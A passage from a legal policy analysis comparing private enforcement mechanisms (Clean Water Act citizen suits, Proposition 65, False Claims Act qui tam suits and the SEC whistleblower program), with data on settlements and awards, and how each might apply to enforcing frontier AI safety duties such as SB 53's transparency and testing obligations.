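The early plaintiffs were mostly large national organizations. Smith found that by the late 1990s, small groups were filing 60% of the suits and large ones 12%. Small groups can still be experienced. Gardner, who studied the notices that citizens must send before suing, found that interest groups and other repeat players bring the large majority of Clean Water Act citizen suits. These repeat players are more likely than one-time plaintiffs to sue after sending notice, and more likely to win or settle favorably.

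Interest groups are significantly less likely to sue where judges are conservative or where the EPA does little enforcing, while neither factor affects whether one-time plaintiffs sue. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun likewise find that suits cluster in states with strong environmental programs, and that relatively few are filed in heavily industrial states with lax programs, such as Texas and Louisiana. Congress meant citizens to step in where government enforcement was weak, but this evidence suggests they more often add to enforcement where it is already strong.

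Langpap and Shimshack, whose 2010 study Gardner summarizes, found that private suits lead public agencies to inspect more and punish less. That could be a sensible division of labor, with the state gathering evidence and citizens using it. It could also mean that some of the penalties citizens win replace ones the government would have imposed.

### What a settlement pays for

*A Cottage Industry* (National Law Review, 2026), an article by a defense lawyer or firm, gives an unusually detailed breakdown of a consent decree between LA Waterkeeper, an environmental group, and Universal Molding, an aluminum manufacturer in Los Angeles County. The company agreed to pay $185,500 for the plaintiff's lawyers and costs, $100,000 to third-party environmental projects, and $40,000 to LA Waterkeeper for monitoring its compliance. These payments make up the whole settlement of just over $325,000, so although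 the threat of penalties produced the settlement, none of the money goes to the Treasury.

The article treats the fees, 57% of the total, as a sign that lawyers' income drives these cases. But the total excludes what the company spent separately to improve the plant's handling of stormwater, and those improvements were the purpose of the law. If they cost $1 million, the fees would be 14% of what the company spent. The article doesn't give their cost, so the share could be higher or lower.

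Its account of the business model is harder to dismiss. California industrial sites upload their stormwater results to a public database. Law firms search it, send 15- to 30-page notices based on a template, and rely on the cost of a defense to make the company settle. Many companies settle before the group files suit, so neither the payment nor the terms become public. The article also reports that the Rose Foundation, which often receives the settlement money for environmental projects, has made grants to groups that bring these suits, including nearly $200,000 to one of them in one year. Congress refused to give plaintiffs a share of the penalties, but some of the settlement money may reach them through these grants.

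### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65 goes further by letting a private enforcer who wins keep a quarter of the civil penalty, with the rest going to the state. California later put a similar split into a labor statute, the Private Attorneys General Act. A general state law also makes losing defendants pay the attorney's fees of plaintiffs whose cases bring a significant public benefit.

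Proposition 65 is mainly a duty to warn. The state keeps a list of about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, and any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing people to one of them. The penalty is up to $2,500 a day for each violation. An enforcer buys a product, sends it to a laboratory, and serves a notice if the test finds a listed chemical and the package has no warning. The enforcer must then wait 60 days before suing, and cannot sue if a public prosecutor is already pursuing the violation. These rules are similar to the Clean Water Act's.

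In other respects, Proposition 65 favors the plaintiff more than the Clean Water Act does. The enforcer sues "in the public interest" in state court and doesn't need to have been injured. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), imposes penalties on a person who "has violated" it, so a company that adds the warning after getting a notice still owes penalties for past violations. A company that thinks the amount of the chemical is too small to require a warning has to prove it, which may take an expert and cost more than settling.

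Enforcers responded to these incentives by sending many notices. An article in the National Law Review counts 5,398 in 2024, from only about 40 enforcers. According to CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), which uses the attorney general's data, businesses agreed to pay about $26.8 million in more than 890 settlements in 2022 and about $101.5 million in more than 1,300 settlements in 2024. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, attributes the money to "bounty hunters", but the California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* explains that the annual summaries include the office's own settlements. The average settlement rose from about $30,000 to about $78,000 in two years, so a few very large cases may account for part of the increase.

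The quarter share of the penalty is a minor part of the reward. The table compares the Universal Molding decree with three examples from the California Attorney General's records. The sardine settlement comes from *60 Day Notice 2024-02224*, and the last two rows come from *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2018*.

| Settlement | Total | Plaintiff's legal fees and costs | Civil penalty | Other payments |
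|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Molding (Clean Water Act) | $325,500 | $185,500 (57%) | $0 | $140,000 |
| Sardines (Proposition 65) | $95,000 | $76,000 (80%) | $10,860 | $8,140 |
| 78 settlements by five clients of one law firm, 2018 (Proposition 65) | $1,606,500 | $1,473,350 (92%) | $133,150 | $0 |
| Three settlements by the nonprofit As You Sow, 2018 (Proposition 65) | $1,073,375 | $999,500 (93%) | $52,000 | $21,875 |

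In the sardine case, the enforcer's quarter of the penalty came to $2,715, compared with $76,000 in fees. Plaintiffs and defendants negotiate the penalty and fees together. A dollar in fees is worth more to the plaintiff's side than a dollar in penalties, because three quarters of the penalty goes to the state. The defendant usually cares only about the total, so both sides have reason to classify as much of the money as possible as fees. The nonprofit's settlements show much the same pattern as the law firm's, so the pattern comes more from the rules than from who the plaintiff is.

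### Attempts to filter out weak cases

Since 2001, California has required a notice about a missing warning to include a certificate of merit, in which the enforcer's lawyer states that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the facts and that the case is reasonable. The supporting evidence goes to the attorney general in confidence. If the case fails because there was no exposure at all, the judge can examine that evidence privately and treat the suit as frivolous. Since 2017, the attorney general has also had to write to both sides after concluding that a claim has no merit.

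Proposition 65's certificate of merit screens out people who have not tested anything. It does little to stop accurate but trivial claims, because a laboratory report showing a small amount of lead is enough to support the certificate, and the company still has to prove that the amount is harmless. The volume of settlements in 2024 suggests that the requirement did not deter enforcers.

A 2013 amendment to Proposition 65 limited what enforcers can collect in four common situations, including when a business serves alcohol without a warning sign. A business that corrects the problem within 14 days and pays a small fixed penalty owes the enforcer no legal fees. Enforcers continued to send notices. The National Law Review article describes one who sent 143 to restaurants in Santa Monica in 2024. Five of those had led to payments of $500 each by the time of the article.

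The attorney general reviews private settlements and can object to them in court, with modest success. California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) lists four examples. In a 2024 case against the tuna company Bumble Bee, the judge overrode the attorney general's objection and approved a settlement that allowed mercury exposure to rise without any warning to consumers. Judges also approved a settlement over propane tanks whose warnings would never have reached the buyer, and one with fees that the court had first called apparently excessive. The objection succeeded only in a case against Amazon, where the parties had to renegotiate the fees while the rest of the settlement was on hold.

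AB 2577 became law in September 2026. Before approving a settlement, judges must now find that it is in the public interest and provides a public benefit. They can approve the warnings immediately while the lawyers' fees are still in dispute. The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) records no opposition, a sign of broad agreement that judges had been approving some bad settlements.

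### Too many warnings, and safer products

CalChamber argues that the threat of suits has led businesses to put warnings on products with negligible risk, and that consumers have learned to ignore them as a result. This is plausible, since a label costs far less than a lawsuit, but CalChamber offers no data on consumer behavior. Court decisions provide firmer evidence that some warnings had a weak basis. In 2025 a federal judge barred the attorney general and all private enforcers from requiring warnings about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry or bake starchy foods. According to National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026), the judge found that scientists disagree about the risk from food and that the state cannot force businesses to convey a disputed message. The attorney general appealed.

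Then, in June 2026, the attorney general conceded the same point about diethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports that private enforcers had filed over 100 lawsuits about it in 2025 and were still filing. Enforcers paid through fees had little reason to drop a claim with a doubtful scientific basis, which is the problem with discretion that Landes and Posner described.

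Attorney General Rob Bonta credits enforcement of Proposition 65 with reducing lead and other toxic chemicals in infant formula, children's jewelry, ceramic tableware, vitamin supplements and other products. In his statement, which the Senate committee's analysis reproduces, he does not separate private cases from the state's own. Private settlements do limit toxic chemicals, though. Bureau Veritas' *California Proposition 65 Settlements* (2026), a testing company's summary, lists one for iced tea that caps lead at 0.5 micrograms and mercury at 0.3 micrograms a day, unless the company uses a warning instead. Many companies would rather change the recipe than print the word "cancer" on the package, and a changed recipe benefits every buyer, including those who never read labels.

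None of these sources weighs the benefits of reformulated products against the pointless labels and legal bills. A reasonable guess is that Proposition 65 has worked best on chemicals that are well established as dangerous and cheap for manufacturers to remove, such as lead in a child's necklace, and worst on chemicals that meet neither condition.

### Which AI duties are similar?

Of the duties in SB 53, the duty to publish transparency reports is closest to Proposition 65's warning requirement. A missing report is as easy to see as a missing warning label, and a plaintiff could prove the breach by comparing the developer's website with the statute. If a private right of action existed, these cases would be cheap to bring and nearly certain to succeed, so attorney's fee awards alone could support them.

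If the law copied the Clean Water Act's present tense, a developer could release a model without the required report, wait for a notice and avoid a suit by publishing within 60 days. That might be acceptable for a late annual update, but it would defeat much of the purpose of a report meant to appear with the model. Proposition 65's "has violated" avoids the problem. In federal court, *Steel Co.* would probably block a suit over a report that the developer had since published. The plaintiffs in *Laidlaw* could also point to neighbors who had stopped swimming in the river, and there is no equivalent for a model that has not yet hurt anyone. A state law that lets people sue in the public interest could avoid both obstacles in a state whose courts allow such suits.

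Private enforcement of AI safety law is less likely to produce the flood of notices that California businesses complain about. Proposition 65 covers every business with at least ten employees, so an enforcer can send the same notice to hundreds of shops. Few companies train frontier models, and each has a large legal department and only a few releases a year. The worse danger is that developers, like businesses that over-warn under Proposition 65, will publish long, vague reports that satisfy every item in the statute but tell readers very little.

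The adherence duty would resemble a discharge permit only if the framework contained commitments as definite as a numeric limit. A promise to run a named test before every release, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated threshold, would be definite enough. A promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards gives a judge no clear standard for measuring the developer's conduct. Another difference is that an AI developer writes its own framework and can loosen it, whereas a public agency writes the limits in a water permit.

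Breaches of the truthfulness and reporting duties mostly leave no public evidence, except where two published documents contradict each other. The care duty is the least similar. Deciding whether a company took reasonable precautions means examining everything it knew and could have done, with experts on both sides, which lowers p and raises C. Clean Water Act plaintiffs avoid that question because Congress replaced it with numeric limits.

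For the Clean Water Act approach to work for the adherence duty, developers would have to publish the equivalent of a monitoring report. For each model, including those used only internally, the report would list the tests the framework required, the date of each, whether the result was above the threshold, and which safeguards were in place on the day of release. A named executive would sign it, with penalties for a false statement. The closest equivalent under SB 53, the summaries of risk from internal use, is confidential. Developers could still keep the test questions and descriptions of any weakness secret, because a plaintiff would need only the result and the date. A developer might still object that publishing a result above the threshold would show attackers which model to steal.

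## The False Claims Act: suing on the government's behalf

Clean Water Act plaintiffs work from public reports. When the evidence of a breach is in a company's internal files, usually only an employee can supply it. The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, gives that employee a financial reason to sue. It allows a private person, called the relator, to bring a qui tam suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers.

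Congress passed the act during the Civil War and strengthened it in 1986, partly because many members thought the Justice Department was too timid. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) quotes Senator Charles Grassley's complaint that the government had completed more than 2,000 fraud investigations in 1984, but the department had successfully prosecuted 181 cases. Only one of those was against a top-100 defense contractor.

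### How a suit runs

The relator hires a lawyer and files the complaint under seal, so the court keeps it secret, even from the defendant. Only the government receives a copy. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, and judges often give it more time. The department can join the case and take the main responsibility for it, or decline and let the relator continue alone. It can also settle the case or ask the judge to dismiss it, even if the relator objects.

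A company found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. The relator receives 15 to 25% of the money if the government joins the case and 25 to 30% if it declines. Congress set the higher rate so that relators would continue their cases when officials refused to act for political reasons. The company also owes the relator's reasonable legal fees.

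The False Claims Act rewards people for telling the government something new. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains that the act bars copycat suits after someone has filed, and bars suits based on "old news" unless the relator was an original source of the information.

The act also deals with part of the bribery problem that Garoupa and Klerman described. Once a relator has filed, a defendant cannot quietly pay them to drop the case, because the judge and the attorney general must both consent in writing to a dismissal. But a relator who was also fired can claim damages for that and keep all of them, so both sides may prefer to label settlement money as compensation for the firing, much as Proposition 65 settlements label it as fees. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the issue let the Justice Department veto such deals. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California,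 however, requires the department to show good cause if it declined to join the case.

Suppose a contractor sends an agency 40 invoices that overcharge it by $1 million in total. The company owes triple the loss ($3 million) plus a penalty of $15,000 per invoice ($600,000), for a total of $3.6 million. The table applies the filing condition to this case, on the assumption that the relator's side spends $100,000 if the government does most of the work on the case and $400,000 if it does not. The chances of success are rough historical averages.

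| | Government joins | Government declines |
|---|---|---|
| Relator's share of a win | $540,000 to $900,000 | $900,000 to $1,080,000 |
| Chance of success | 90% | 10% |
| Relator's costs | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Average result after costs | +$476,000 to +$800,000 | –$270,000 to –$252,000 |

A relator who continued alone would need about a 30% chance of winning to break even. If the overcharge were $10 million, a 10% chance would be enough, because the relator's share would be at least $7.65 million. Large frauds therefore attract relators whether or not the government helps. These figures leave out the risk to the relator's career.

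### Filings and recoveries

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. The previous record was 980, a year earlier. The government opened only 401 matters of its own. Settlements and judgments reached a record $6.9 billion, of which qui tam suits produced $5.3 billion.

The record total may not last. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that about $2.8 billion of it came from three verdicts that the defendants are appealing. Without them, the total would be about $4.1 billion, well below the $6.2 billion of 2014. Relators get their share when the defendant pays, so the appeals also explain why they received only $330 million, about 6% of the qui tam money, when the legal minimum is normally 15%. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year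 in 2025*, by the Anti-Fraud Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, lists a $1.6 billion judgment against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark among the unpaid amounts.

The government had declined to join both of those cases, so declined cases brought in 43% of the qui tam money in 2025, compared with 10% from 1986 to 2024.

Health care accounts for 57% of all qui tam suits since 1986 and 77% of the money. Defense accounts for 10% of the suits, although it was the main target at first, with 21 of the 31 suits filed in 1987. The recent growth is in suits that concern neither health care nor defense, which rose from 324 in 2023 to 798 in 2025. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* mentions customs duties and pandemic relief among its priorities, which probably explains some of the increase.

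Health care dominates partly because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs, are so large, and partly because the government can't easily check what it is buying. A doctor decides that a patient needs a procedure, performs it and sends the bill, and the official who pays has little evidence besides the doctor's own paperwork. An agency that buys access to an AI model is in a similar position if it relies on the developer's account of the safety tests.

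### Why the government's choice matters so much

Engstrom collected data on more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. About 90% of the cases the Justice Department joined succeeded, and about 90% of those it declined failed, according to Stanford Law School's *David Freeman Engstrom on Qui Tam*. Relators' odds in declined cases later improved somewhat, as defendants' success rate fell from 91% in 2010 to about 85% later in the decade (HSF Kramer, *Digging into FCA Stats*, 2021).

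Defense lawyers and some judges conclude that the declined cases were weak. Relators' lawyers reply that the department wins because it can get documents and witnesses from the agency that the company allegedly defrauded, and because it can threaten to bar the company from all future government business, which would destroy many contractors. If the defense lawyers are right, letting relators go on alone mostly wastes money, but if the relators' lawyers are right, good cases fail because the government stayed out.

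Engstrom's results mostly contradict the criticism that the Justice Department chooses cases for partisan reasons or without regard to their merits. But they also show that it decides strategically, based on its workload, whether it could otherwise block a bad settlement, and who the defendant is. It is less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or the leading defense contractors.

That last result matters for AI because several frontier developers, including Google, Amazon and Meta, are part of Fortune 100 companies. The threat of a ban is also weaker when the government has few other suppliers. Engstrom cites a relator, whose case the department had declined, who told Congress that only a few shipyards can build submarines. Similarly, few companies can supply a frontier model.

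### Relators and their lawyers

Critics often say that "professional" relators file many suits without inside knowledge. Engstrom (2012) found in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* that repeat relators file nearly a fifth of all suits. They win less often than first-time relators but recover much more when they do win, so excluding them would probably cost the government money. Law firms that specialize in these cases win more often and find larger frauds.

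Business rivals, a different kind of outsider, often win their suits but recover little. In *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, Tushnet (2012) reports Engstrom's suggestion that rivals may use the suits as one tactic in a wider commercial dispute and care less about the amount recovered. AI developers compete for government contracts and understand each other's products, so a rival could plausibly act as a relator.

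### Do the suits prevent fraud?

*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) estimates how much Medicare saved because of whistleblower suits. The paper examines four groups of large, successful cases, which together involved hundreds of defendants. For each group, it compares Medicare spending on the treatment the relators identified with a benchmark built from other kinds of care, whose spending had risen in a similar way but which no such suit had touched. The estimated effect is the gap between the two after the first suit was filed.

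The settlements in these cases came to $1.9 billion, while spending fell by $18.9 billion over the first five years, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitute treatments. The Justice Department, the courts and the health department together spent less than $108.5 million handling all whistleblower suits in 2018. A separate case study of a spine operation found no evidence that patients suffered.

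Leder-Luis chose the largest successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves much less. Of the 3,269 health care suits in the data, only 36% recovered any money, and the median settlement among those was $1.5 million. The estimate also leaves out the cost to companies that defended themselves against weak suits. But it also omits the savings from frauds that other companies never attempted because they feared a relator. Even if the true savings from these four groups were a quarter of the estimate, they would be more than twice the settlements.

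Leder-Luis also points out that a relator's share depends on what the government has already lost, not on the losses the suit will prevent. A small fraud that would have continued for decades may be worth stopping but pay too little to justify a lawyer's time. This flaw would be worse for AI safety, because the size of a developer's invoices has little to do with how dangerous its model is. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. Triple damages on a $1 contract are $3, so nearly all of a relator's reward would have to come from the penalty for each claim.

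### Safety promises and false claims

A developer that publicly promises to test its models and then skips the tests is not liable under the False Claims Act, because it has not asked the government for money. The same false promise in a contract with a federal agency could be fraud. The relator would have to show that the developer knew the promise was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that the promise was material to the government's decision to pay.

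The U.S. Supreme Court explained materiality in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). The relators' teenage daughter had died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic, where many of the staff lacked the required licenses or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid as though qualified people had treated her. The justices held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it misleads by omission, but they called the materiality standard "demanding". A violation is not material merely because the contract gave the government the right to refuse payment. If officials knew about the violation and paid anyway, their payment is strong evidence that it was not material.

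*Escobar* creates a difficulty for AI cases. If newspapers report that a developer skipped tests its contract required, and the agency keeps paying because its staff depend on the model, the developer would have a strong defense. The relator's case is strongest when the agency did not know about the violation, or when it stopped paying as soon as it found out.

The government can also end a whistleblower's suit, as it did in a recent case about vaccine trials. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. Ventavia fired her on the day she reported its practices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She sued, alleging that the trial data were unreliable and that the government would not have bought the vaccine if it had known. The Justice Department declined to join the case but later moved to dismiss it, arguing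 that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the FDA with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* in November 2026, writing that "the claims remain the Government's to control".

Jackson also lost her claim that Ventavia had illegally punished her. The trial judge found that she had not adequately alleged conduct that the act protects, or that Ventavia knew of any such conduct. The act protects people who try to stop fraud against the government, so it may not protect an AI researcher who complains only that a model is unsafe, even if the developer sells that model to the Pentagon.

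### The cybersecurity cases

The closest precedents for AI safety come from computer security. Defense contracts require companies that handle sensitive information to follow 110 published security controls. In 2021, the Justice Department announced that it would use the False Claims Act against contractors that lied about their security. Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026) lists cybersecurity as an area where the department is expanding its efforts.

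Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million in 2022 after its former head of cybersecurity, Brian Markus, accused it of misleading the Defense Department and NASA about its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The government declined to join the suit, but Markus took it to trial. The company settled on the second day, and he received $2.61 million, or 29% of the settlement.

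MORSECORP, a smaller defense contractor, paid $4.6 million in 2025. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the security list. A consultant it hired later calculated a score of –142, but the company left the old score in the government's records for almost a year. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it reported passing its safety tests and kept quiet when an outside evaluator found otherwise.

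Illumina sold gene-sequencing machines to federal agencies, allegedly with known security weaknesses in their software. It settled for $9.8 million in 2025, denying the allegations, and the whistleblower received $1.9 million. The Justice Department maintained that the bills were false whether or not any hacker had exploited the weaknesses. A similar theory for AI would let a whistleblower sue over skipped safety tests before the model had hurt anyone.

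Settlements do not bind later courts, so a judge could still reject that theory. The cases also depended on a detailed standard that the government had written into its contracts. If an agency's contract for an AI model listed the tests the model must pass and required a signed statement of the results, employees could enforce those terms under the existing act. But the contract would cover only what the government buys, so a developer could still use a riskier model internally.

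### The constitutional challenge

In September 2024, Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first to hold that qui tam suits violate the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which governs how the government fills its offices. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had brought the case, accusing her employer of Medicare fraud. Mizelle reasoned that a relator exercises executive power by deciding whom to sue in the name of the United States and on what grounds, and must therefore be a properly appointed officer.

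The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Florida, rejected that conclusion on September 1, 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that the judges based their decision solely on the fact that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment and cannot pass to anyone else. The court did not decide whether relators use executive power.

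It sent two other arguments back to Mizelle: that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that only the President can "take Care" that the laws are faithfully executed. Under both, someone who answers to nobody in government should not decide when the government sues. Defenders reply that Congress has authorized qui tam suits since the 1790s, that relators pursue a private interest in their share, and that the Justice Department keeps enough control because it can take over a case or seek to end it.

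Government control over the suits is a weak point in that defense. Li (2025), in *Revisiting the False Claims Act*, observes that the act's constitutionality rests largely on powers that the department rarely uses, and proposes giving it more reason to use them. The *Jackson* case shows that the powers are real. But Congress strengthened the suits for cases where the government doesn't want to enforce the law, and more control would make them less useful in those cases.

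As of December 2026, relators can sue throughout the country. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) lists four other federal appeals courts that had already rejected constitutional challenges to the provisions. The Supreme Court could still disagree. Justice Thomas wrote in 2023 that there were substantial arguments against qui tam suits, and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett wanted the Court to consider the question in a suitable case.

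### A qui tam clause in an AI safety law

Engstrom cites legal scholars' proposals for similar arrangements in antitrust, securities, civil rights, tax and environmental law. Such a clause in a frontier AI safety law would let a private person sue over a breach of the law itself, whether or not the government had bought anything.

A qui tam clause would help plaintiffs establish standing in federal court. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed relators to sue because Congress had in effect assigned them part of the government's own claim, so the government's injury counted as theirs. The plaintiffs in *Steel Co.* had no such assignment. A qui tam clause in a state law would also largely avoid the dispute over presidential power, because the relator would be acting for the state.

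Because the government would have no loss to triple, the reward would depend on the penalty. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million, an employee who proved one violation would receive at most $300,000 if the state declined to join the suit and $250,000 if it joined, before paying a lawyer's contingency fee. Many researchers at frontier developers probably earn more than that in a year. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a maximum penalty of $10 million, which would raise those figures to $3 million and $2.5 million. Raising the penalty would probably do more to bring insiders forward than raising their percentage.

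Sealed filing has one advantage for AI safety, which is that an employee could hand over evidence of a dangerous weakness without publishing it. The disadvantage is delay, since the median health care suit takes 2.6 years from filing to closure, and much of that time can pass under seal. Developers now replace their models within months, and the public would not hear about the problem while the seal lasted. A law could set a short, fixed deadline and let the judge order urgent safety measures in the meantime.

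A qui tam clause would also change the state's role. The attorney general's office was free to ignore the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. Under the clause, it would have to join the case, decline it or ask a judge to dismiss it. If it declined, a relator with the test results could continue the case. The Midas Project might not qualify as a relator, because a clause copied from the federal act would exclude some claims based on public information. Legislators who wanted watchdog groups to sue would have to drop or narrow that exclusion.

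*Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (Engstrom 2013) examines what can go wrong when an agency screens private suits. The agency may lack the expertise to judge a case, be too close to the industry, or respond to political pressure. All three are plausible here. Few state lawyers can judge whether a model has long-range autonomy, and a state that depends on AI companies for tax revenue may not want to embarrass one. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring the attorney general to give public reasons for ending a case and letting a judge review them. It would still want the attorney general to be able to dismiss some suits, because Landes and Posner worried about suits over harmless conduct.

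## Rewards for insiders: the SEC whistleblower program

A relator has to file a lawsuit and may have to pursue it alone for years. With a whistleblower bounty, an insider only has to give information to a government agency. The agency brings the case, and the insider collects a percentage of the penalty. The best-known American program belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of shares and other investments. Congress created the program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis.

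### From tip to reward

Anyone can send the SEC a tip, including people who do not work for the company. To qualify for a reward, they must come forward before the authorities ask, with information from their own knowledge or analysis. If the tip leads to a case with sanctions of more than $1 million, they can apply for 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC pays rewards from a fund financed by sanctions. The fund held about $319 million at the end of September 2025.

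The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) explains how the agency sets the percentage. The SEC normally pays the full 30% if that comes to no more than $5 million. For larger awards, it weighs how important the information was and how much the person helped investigators. It may pay more to people who first used their company's internal reporting system, and it pays less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In 2025 it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement in the misconduct. One whistleblower that year had identified key witnesses and documents but received no payment, because the SEC had not yet collected anything in the case.

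Whistleblowers can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits the tip for them. If their employer finds out and punishes them, they can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018* (2018) notes that the Supreme Court, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who told only a manager has to rely on the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which offers single back pay.

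In the filing condition, a bounty program lowers C because the agency pays for the investigation and the lawsuit. But p also depends on whether the agency pursues the case. If the government declines a relator's case, the relator can continue alone, whereas an SEC whistleblower whose tip the agency does not pursue can only wait.

### What the program pays

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. The awards come to about $4,000 for each of the 15,000 tips from everyone else. That figure is only a rough guide, because awards usually go to tips from earlier years and an employee with documents has much better odds than an outsider who only suspects wrongdoing.

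| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The first three rows come from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and the last from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. A single award of $279 million made up almost half of the 2023 total. Wang found that by early August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's money, in awards of $50 million, $20 million and $7 million. Another 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

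The payments also depend on how much enforcement the SEC does. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the agency's enforcement actions fell to 348 in fiscal 2026 and the money it obtained to about $1.1 billion. However good the evidence, a whistleblower gets nothing if the agency no longer pursues that type of case. Whistleblowers' lawyers say the SEC has also become stricter with applicants. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating, because only large sums persuade senior executives to come forward.

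### Who finds fraud

The most influential evidence for paying insiders predates the SEC program. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and his colleagues started from securities class actions, reasoning that law firms sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price, and removed cases that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to work out who had first exposed the fraud.

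Employees revealed 17% of the frauds that someone other than the company exposed. Auditors revealed 10%, the SEC 7%, and law firms and shareholders 3% each. The employees' share may be an underestimate, since a journalist credited with a story may have had a secret tip from an insider.

Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries to test the effect of money on whistleblowing. Health care companies bill the government, so their staff can often bring qui tam suits and collect a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after controls for some other differences between industries, including how heavily the government regulates them. The study was not an experiment and included only 27 employee whistleblowers in total, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the reward.

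Among these employees, 82% of those who gave their names said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job. James Bingham exposed accounting problems at Xerox, and his lawyer said he would never get a job in corporate America again. Ted Beatty, a former trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to make money from what he knew by betting against the company's shares. He stopped when he realized this was insider trading, then offered his information to an investor, a newspaper and the government, but none would pay. A lawyer for shareholders gave him a small consulting contract. The SEC program later gave insiders a legal way to be paid for such information.

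### False tips and bypassed managers

Critics expect rewards to attract false accusations and to draw employees away from internal channels, where managers might fix a problem faster than an agency could. An early draft of *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019) gave both concerns some support. In its sample of False Claims Act suits, only half of the whistleblowers had first reported internally, and only 30% of the suits settled.

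Those figures do not show what the money changed, since the same people might have sued without it. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested this more directly on more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. At different times, three federal appeals courts made whistleblowing more lucrative in their regions, for example by strengthening whistleblowers' position in settlement talks. The study compared suits in those regions with suits elsewhere, before and after each decision. The number of suits rose by 6.9%. The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, and the share of suits it joined and the share that settled each rose by about three percentage points. If the extra money had mostly attracted weak cases, those shares should have fallen. The proportion of whistleblowers who had reported internally first did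 not fall.

Dyck and colleagues also found that a smaller share of suits looked frivolous in health care than in other industries. Both findings come from settings where the whistleblower needs a lawyer willing to file a lawsuit, which filters out many bad claims. An SEC tip needs only an online form, and two people sent 12,000 of them. Bad tips mainly burden the staff who sort them, because a tip that the agency throws away does the company little harm.

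The SEC encourages internal reporting by counting it in a whistleblower's favor when setting an award. *Digital Realty* discourages it, because employees who go to their manager first have weaker legal protection until they also tell the SEC. Crowell & Moring attributes part of that year's record number of tips to the ruling. SB 53 avoids this problem by protecting safety staff who report to a manager.

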